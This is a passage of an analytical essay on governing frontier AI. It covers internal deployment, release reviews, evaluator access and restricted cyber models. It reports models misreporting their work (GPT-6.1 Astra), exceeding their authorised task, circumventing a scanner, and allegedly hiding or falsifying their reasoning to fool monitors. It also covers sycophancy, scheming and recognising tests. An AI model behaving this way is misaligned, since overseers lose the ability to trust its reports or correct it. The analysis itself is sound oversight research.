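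Developers can therefore learn from gradual deployment only if the first failures are small and someone notices them. OpenAI's model described what it was doing, which made its failure easy to notice. If a model concealed a vulnerability in the company's code, staff might learn nothing from it until much later.

OpenAI is right that a test never fully matches real use, but the GitHub case supports longer tests at least as strongly as it supports early deployment. By OpenAI's account, the problem occurred during an internal evaluation, so the case does not show that only live use could have revealed it. A long evaluation in a properly sealed environment could have revealed the same persistence without the model reaching the public internet. OpenAI itself says that evaluations should match the length of the work a model does in practice.

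### Tests and rules before employees get access

METR's minimum of testing a model before widespread internal use would close much of the timing gap. But it does not specify how many employees may use a model before its use counts as widespread, and even one researcher's agent can do damage if it has access to sensitive systems.

Stix and colleagues go further, arguing that companies should explicitly extend their safety policies to internal deployment and test models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend, before employees start using them. Otherwise, they argue, a company might unknowingly hand its research to a scheming model, which could gain resources and influence over its successors as it worked.

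The proposal combines testing for scheming with other measures, since no such test is certain to succeed. Rules would determine who may use a model and for what, with more sensitive access limited to fewer people. An internal deployment team would handle technical monitoring and human review, and a separate board would supervise deployment decisions. Before internal use began, the company would write a system card and share it with selected staff and government agencies. It would also prepare emergency plans with governments.

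The authors looked for precedents in industries that handle biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where restrictions on access and use can begin before a product reaches the market. They call their framework a first prototype and address it to the companies. A company that adopted all of it would still largely supervise itself, and under commercial pressure it could weaken its own rules without the public finding out.

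#### What OpenAI's framework covers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk to include severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That definition would cover all three of METR's risks. But the framework's risk assessment covers internal models only in some cases, where they might get around oversight, and OpenAI does not specify those cases.

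The effect differs among the three risks:

- Theft: OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires approval from several people. These protections do not depend on release.
- Misuse by staff: OpenAI screens and trains its personnel and monitors for unusual activity. The framework does not extend its assessment of internal models to what an employee could do with one, for example in biology.
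- Unintended behaviour: the framework can cover an internal model that might evade oversight. However, apart from AI self-improvement, OpenAI describes its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

The Preparedness Framework's safeguards for large-scale internal use fill part of this gap. OpenAI says its practices sometimes go further than the law requires, but outsiders don't know enough about them to judge whether they fill the rest.

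### Disclosure and outside access

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a standard set of facts about their internal models:

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; the share of internal computing that they use |
| Usage | The tasks they do; how long they work without human direction; what proportion of changes to the training code a human expert reviews |
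| Safeguards | Which monitoring is in place; whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors; results of tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many employees have access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

The second row is probably the most informative for the effort it takes to fill in, since it shows how much damage a failure could do before a person notices. A model that works unattended for days and changes training code that nobody reviews is a greater concern than one that has slightly better test scores but whose changes are all checked by a human expert.

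Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Figures on computing could reveal their strategy to competitors or push those competitors to automate faster, and details of safeguards could help attackers, or even the models themselves, evade them. The proposal is for developers to publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. They would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner, so the schedule would also cover models that change constantly. Anthropic showed that some of this is practical by publishing detailed results for Mythos, including a large advance in hacking ability, before releasing it.

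A disclosure is only the developer's own account, so it leaves out flaws the developer doesn't know about. Testers with outside access can find some of these. In an example from the same paper, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI has since agreed to give access to four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet a commitment in a White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will see selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions. Apollo will assess whether the models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest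 reinforcement learning run. This access is much closer than a published summary to what an independent check requires, but OpenAI still grants it based on what it thinks each evaluation needs, and the arrangement covers only selected models.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the rule as experimental and a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei also wants lawmakers to require a wait, perhaps of 60 to 90 days.

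A 14-day wait is short. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. By a rough calculation, staff who used no AI for 14 days would lose about seven days of progress. The real loss would be smaller, because they could still use earlier models. On the same assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back at most 30 to 45 days. Amodei defends the wait by arguing that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and he says Anthropic may lengthen it.

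The wait Lotz describes starts when training ends. Anthropic has said its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development, so the rule would have little effect unless it also restricted checkpoints saved during training.

Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the delay. The exemption is reasonable, since holding up safety research would defeat the delay's purpose. But much work makes models both safer and more useful. For example, training a model to follow instructions over long sessions made OpenAI's model safer and presumably more useful too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, objects that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

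Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay addresses METR's point about theft more directly than any restriction on use, because it postpones the creation of weights that could be stolen.

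Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that much remained to be fixed while the company was already using powerful models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

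Outsiders cannot check the delay directly because they had not seen the original schedule. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. In an October document, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. Anthropic has accepted having evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could check later delays and the 14-day rule if their terms allow it.

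Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to Global News. The word "full" suggests that some employees could use it in the meantime. That resembles the limited start OpenAI recommends, and it reduces the number of people and systems exposed to a failure. Anthropic had also recently paused general releases of new frontier models, but the effect of that pause on internal risk is less obvious.

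### When a model stays inside the company

Withholding a model protects the public from anyone who would misuse it and gives the developer time to improve the safeguards, but it does not necessarily stop employees from using the model. In the invented example at the start, only employees had access for the 47 days before partner companies gained it. If the developer had cancelled both partner access and public release because the model seemed too dangerous, the period of employee-only access would have had no end date.

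If a developer keeps a model for internal use only, controls tied to a planned release, such as the main review, might never begin. Independent researchers could examine the model only by invitation, while the developer could keep using it to help develop its successors.

Whether using a model only internally is safer than releasing it depends on why the model is dangerous. If the main danger is that it would help criminals break into computers, not releasing it removes most of the risk. If it tends to escape its sandbox, internal use leaves it with the people and systems that give it the most access.

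A company can also have commercial reasons to keep a model to itself. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies might reduce external releases to gain a competitive advantage. AI researchers are among these companies' scarcest and most expensive workers, so a company that automates their work first could extend its lead while revealing little to rivals. But withholding a model also loses the company sales and market position. Tech Trenches reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is holding a model back for safety or for advantage unless it discloses what its staff are doing with the model.

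#### The staff concerns reported in November

The possibility that companies might keep models internal indefinitely became a public issue on 24 November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion was to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

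These claims come from unnamed sources, as does the report that some employees expect executives to put profit before safety. More than two dozen sources is a substantial number for a news report, but it isn't enough to show how common the view is among the companies' thousands of staff, and people who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The companies' on-the-record replies are more limited. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

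Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only a week earlier, which shows that ordinary releases can continue during a debate about the most powerful unreleased systems. There is firmer evidence that the unreleased systems are capable. A mathematician used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof, but it doesn't show whether the model follows rules.

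The unnamed sources' most consequential claim to Mills is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI's long-running model, by contrast, wrote down that it was circumventing a scanner. If newer models do conceal their intentions, a monitor that reads whole action sequences would still have the actions but would lose the clearest evidence of their purpose. Neither company's reply to Mills confirms the claim. The outside groups now gaining access to OpenAI's records of flagged behaviour and interventions are well placed to test it.

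One compromise under discussion is to offer the most powerful models only through products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use. Such products would not remove those risks. The products would bring in some outside users, but customers who receive only a finished proof or analysis would have little chance to see how the model behaved while producing it.

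## The release review and later changes to the model

OpenAI has published more detail about its release procedure than about most of its other controls. The public version of its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, though much of it goes back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI does not give every release a full review. It applies its Preparedness Framework to a new or updated deployment only if the model could plausibly cross a capability threshold and no existing safeguards report covers the resulting risk. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

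### The steps of OpenAI's review

OpenAI's staff start with automated capability tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use the model's highest settings and the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. In biology, the tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI relies on automation because slower tests would not keep up now that it can improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

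The results go into a Capabilities Report for the advisory group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or order a "deep dive" that may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. But if the automated scores stay below the preset level, the group may recommend no further action. The review can therefore end before any expert has looked for an ability that the automated tests missed.

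For a model over a threshold, staff next examine the safeguards. They list the ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, and decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result is good enough. To test safeguards against malicious users, they might measure how much effort a jailbreak takes, how quickly the company fixes a known one, or how many accounts testers can open without detection. To test safeguards against a misbehaving model, testers can train a deliberately hostile agent and check whether the monitors catch it. They can also have the model try to break weakened copies of the security controls, since a model that fails is unlikely to break the real ones.

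OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on a model with safeguards switched on, and now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every question on a dangerous subject scores badly on such a test, but a low score is weak evidence of how hard the refusals are to get around.

The findings go into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It also considers what other companies' models already make possible. If OpenAI confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the competitor. The same model could therefore pass a review it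 had previously failed because of a competitor's release.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Company leaders appoint the advisory group's members and chair and can decide without the group, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This arrangement concentrates responsibility but makes the advisory group a weak check on leaders determined to release a model.

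ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the 2025 version clearly better than the one before, but objected that it does not say how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The objection is sound. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and the people who decide what is sufficient are the people who want to release the model.

Outsiders learn the outcome of the release review from the system card. The Preparedness assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts only on page 71. Earlier chapters cover jailbreaks, false statements, obedience to restrictions, unauthorised communication between agents, and how well monitors can read the model's reasoning. The chapter on internal deployment takes up less than a page.

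### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic once reviewed models in a similar way, and OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3 of that policy, in force since 24 February 2026, relies on risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic assesses its models and safeguards together, including models that only employees use. It still tests major models at release and publishes their system cards. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how the model changes the previous analysis.

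The two schedules leave different periods uncovered. Suppose the invented developer introduced earlier, whose staff began using a model on 15 March, published risk reports on 1 April and 1 October. The first report would cover the model after 17 days of internal use, compared with 97 days for the release review, but it would not cover the version released on 1 July. The second report would cover the 1 September update a month late. The release review covers the July version but comes after most of the internal use, and it covers the September update only if someone decides that the update is important enough.

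Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 73 days later, so two releases could easily fall between reports six months apart. Anthropic's explanations for significantly more capable models partly fill the gap between reports, but only when the company recognises that a model qualifies.

A risk report also affects a release less directly. OpenAI's procedure ends in a decision about a particular model, whereas a periodic report may describe a risk that customers and employees already face. Version 3 dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. If the company lacks a significant lead over competitors, it no longer promises to stop.

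### The version tested and the version sold

Even a well-timed review may examine an earlier version of the model than the one customers get, because training often continues while the testers work. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, more than 100 outside testers tried snapshots of it from different stages of training and safety work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Testing an early snapshot can reveal problems while the developer still has time to fix them. But the results may not apply to the final version, since later training may introduce new flaws or remove serious ones that the testers found.

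The tools can differ too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a scaffold, the software around a model, can change its performance significantly while the model itself stays the same. They want evaluators to know which tools and permissions the released product will have, and to see the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before a user writes anything. Without the system prompt, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model cannot answer a dangerous question or has instructions not to.

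Some differences in safeguards are deliberate. A test of dangerous abilities needs a version that rarely refuses, while a test of the safeguards needs the version that customers will use. A developer makes a mistake by combining the two results as if they described the same model. If the capability test used a checkpoint from May and the safeguard test used one from June, neither test shows how well the June safeguards block dangerous abilities the model gained in between.

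Repeating the automated tests on the final checkpoint is an easy partial remedy. Repeating the expert and outside tests is harder, because the company would have to leave the model unchanged for weeks while people test it.

Tests can mislead even when they are run on the right version of a model. In December 2026 OpenAI warned that a model may pass its safety tests and still behave differently with other users, instructions and tools, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). Fixed tests cover only known problems, and a model may recognise a test and adjust its answers. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in use. OpenAI found that models which reasoned more about how they were being judged heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. The company now combines fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search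 for violations.

### How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators usually have less time to test a model than the developer's own staff. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures and quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did much of the research, which miclchen spot-checked, and miclchen advises readers to consult the originals. Several of the evaluators are government bodies or nonprofits, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

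| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
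| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 agree if the one in the system card is in working days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not in the table, but Charnock and colleagues report a period of a week or less, citing Anthropic's system card.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most such evaluations. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest to this. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, but shared preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. The list covers only models with published figures, so other evaluators may have had longer, but the listed times show no sign of increasing as the models became more capable.

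Lack of time affected the review of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. This was more useful than a hurried approval because readers of the system card could see that the question was still open.

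Evaluators can typically run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. They rarely have time to design a test for a new kind of behaviour or to repeat one that failed for technical reasons. A longer review adds delay, and the developer may also change the model so much in four weeks that the evaluators end up with an outdated version. A developer could reduce this problem by giving access early and reserving the last few days for the final checkpoint.

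In August, OpenAI announced that it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities before deployment. It also promised guidance and security measures for handling the riskier abilities, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The system card is dated 3 September, so testers who waited until OpenAI first said that it could not rule out a Critical rating had 27 days.

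### How much evaluators can see

Time is only one limit. Charnock and colleagues also classify access by what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. They combine these into three access levels:

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Send requests and read the answers and reasoning; use versions without refusals or classifiers | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also inspect and change its internal activity |
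| Information | System prompt, tools, and the design and performance of safeguards | Also detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | Also full test reports and details of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

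The probabilities at Level 2 matter because dangerous answers may be rare. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 500 times has about a 95% chance of never seeing it, while customers who make millions of requests will see it many times. An evaluator who can read the probabilities may be able to calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works best when the evaluator already knows which answer to look for.

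At Level 3, evaluators can look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming on a test. They can also alter its internal activity to bring out abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning. But people with this much access might reconstruct parts of the model or leak a way around its safeguards. The authors think developers can manage most of the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, and they consider Level 2 clearly feasible for companies. The evidence for Level 3 comes mainly from open-weight models. In January 2026, the authors knew of no outside evaluator that had tried Level 3 testing on a closed model.

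They intend the levels to match three standards in the EU code, with Level 1 as the minimum, though this is their interpretation of an open-ended text. If it is right, most of the evaluations in the earlier table allowed less time than even Level 1 requires, regardless of how much access the evaluators had. With three working days, UK AISI could have made little use of access to a model's internals.

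#### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside groups go further in some respects. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training runs, which resembles Level 3. Transluce will look for omissions in OpenAI's alignment tests. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

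In September, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

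Slack access could help an evaluator find communication gaps like those described earlier. In the Hugging Face case, a team knew of the agents' message board weeks before the responsible leaders did. An evaluator who sees only the records OpenAI selects and talks only to approved staff could miss what that team knew.

Four months is much longer than any period in the table, but these first assessments focus on training and internal use. They may not give outsiders more time with each version that OpenAI puts on sale.

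### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outside testers examined GPT-4o for months before its launch in 2024. Over the following year, OpenAI released several major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness under the same name. It rolled out one of these on 24 and 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its revised Preparedness Framework. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

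*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

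The new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and approved the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions had made the problem obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could act quickly because it still had the old version and ran the model on its own servers. Even so, ChatGPT's users had the faulty version for several days, and some asked it for advice on personal matters.

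OpenAI then changed its rules to require explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a release even if the company could not measure them well, and qualitative warnings could outweigh a successful user trial. OpenAI also planned to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

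The release process lacked both a test for the way the update had changed the model and someone with the authority to stop the release because the model seemed wrong. A stricter capability review would not have prevented this failure, because the update made the model no better at hacking or biology, and flattery falls far short of severe harm as the framework defines it.

### New tools and longer running times

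A developer can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. Web access lets it look up information it lacks, and permission to run programs lets it test its own work. More running time lets it try again after a failure.

Extra attempts can greatly increase a model's chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of attempts and can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, it has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A review that allowed ten attempts would badly understate what a customer could do if the developer later raised the time limit enough to allow 100. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the increase could be smaller if the model repeats its mistakes or larger if it learns from them.

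OpenAI allows for this by treating a capability test as a lower bound and promising to reassess its tests as methods improve. It also lists "significant new features" among the changes that can make an earlier report out of date. But a product team may see a longer time limit as an ordinary service improvement. The review starts only if that team recognises the change as a safety matter and tells the people who run the tests.

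### What triggers a fresh review

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reviews a model again if a change in how the company offers it makes the old reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Such changes include letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing its weights. Smaller updates need a review if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a version it fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in abilities. This rule is partly circular, since the company may need to test an update to discover that its abilities have increased unexpectedly. The rule saves effort on hundreds of harmless changes, but several small gains could add up to a large one even if no single update appears significant.

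OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly fills this gap. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training, new integrations or a serious incident could provide such grounds. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. Every six months it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

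The six-monthly check has exceptions. OpenAI need not update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if a more capable model is less than a month from release. The last exception saves OpenAI from updating a report that will soon be out of date, but customers may keep using the older model long after the new one is released.

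Until version 3 of its policy, Anthropic called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. It now relies on the reporting interval and its own judgement of whether a model is significantly more capable. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. Google DeepMind extended the practice to some large-scale internal deployments.

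All three companies let their own staff decide whether a change is large enough to require a new review. The law has its own tests for a material change, and customers who modify a model raise a separate problem. One simple improvement would be to record every change to the weights, tools, time limits and safeguards, run the automated tests on each combination before release, and reserve the full review for combinations whose scores change. OpenAI already has most of what this requires, but it has promised the lighter tests only "from time to time", and automated tests might not have caught the GPT-4o problem.

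### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human help. Because of its test results, the company decided not to release the model, and it confirmed this on 28 September.

The tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in some cases the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. A user who receives a false account of the work is less likely to notice that the model exceeded its instructions, so the two faults are worse together.

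Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. OpenAI had already seen this trade-off in its long-running internal model, whose persistence made it useful but also dangerous, because it sometimes continued past a restriction. The new model would have looked like an improvement on a test that measured only completed tasks.

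Jain cited the model's behaviour and mentioned no capability threshold. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied the rule it adopted after the GPT-4o failure, which allows bad behaviour to block a launch, rather than its High and Critical thresholds. The decision also shows the value of reviewing updates separately. GPT-6 Astra had been approved less than four weeks earlier, and carrying that approval over to version 6.1 would have released the more deceptive model to customers.

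The case is favourable evidence about OpenAI's review, since the company gave up a planned launch on the eve of its developer conference. The evidence is limited because OpenAI did not give the failure rates or the pass mark when it announced the decision. Outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or whether a model with the same results would fail again under more commercial pressure.

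On 18 November, after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Judging by its number, the new model seems to have replaced the shelved one, but it is unclear whether OpenAI retrained GPT-6.1 or started from another checkpoint. Cancelling a launch also doesn't necessarily end a model's use inside the company. In the same account, OpenAI said that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions to move a model from one stage to the next, so it is unclear how often the group does this for models that customers will never see.

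## Restricted access and the move to general release

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google limited some models to selected customers. These models are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, a skill that security staff need as much as criminals do.

Anthropic began restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic offered it to 11 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, choosing those whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of these, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's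 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two are the same model, as are their 5.1 successors. Classifiers check what people ask Fable, and if a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tells the user when this happens. In early data it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable performed practically as well as Mythos.

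Anthropic lifts only the safeguards that would block a user's work, since a bank's security team, for example, does not need help designing biological viruses. Glasswing partners got the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still on.

This arrangement lets Anthropic sell a very capable model to everyone without training a second one, but the separation between general and approved access depends heavily on software around the model. Anyone who found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, could use Fable to get much of what Anthropic reserves for approved users. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one and failed, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress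 towards one in a brief first attempt.

OpenAI builds more of the difference between restricted and general access into the model itself. In August it gave selected customers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with further training in security work and fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% for approved defenders, for whom OpenAI removes the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference on these requests because Sol still refused them, so a jailbreak that bypassed only the filters would help an attacker little.

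A separately trained model has the drawback of needing its own review. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber and rated it High, below Critical, but customers got the model before OpenAI published its system card.

### How applicants qualify

Glasswing was small enough for Anthropic to choose partners individually. On 6 October the company opened a larger scheme, which its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides into three tiers. In the table, a penetration test is a simulated attack that the system's owner has authorised.

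| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

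Individuals must prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe the work they want to do, and the higher tiers require evidence. A penetration-testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A company's own team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government.

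Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. Some uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier. Approved organisations may work on their own systems but need separate permission to serve customers, who may not prompt the model themselves.

By default, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Mythos models for 30 days and logs every time a person views it. It uses these records for safety and does not train on them. But organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that does not yet support human review of automated alerts, only organisations with such an exemption can join the programme. Anthropic therefore has no stored conversations to examine for some users with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned system in which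 automated checks would run on records that stay in the customer's infrastructure.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Some limits apply automatically. For example, if an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its number of approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic must first find out about other violations, which is harder without stored records.

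### The programmes at OpenAI and Google

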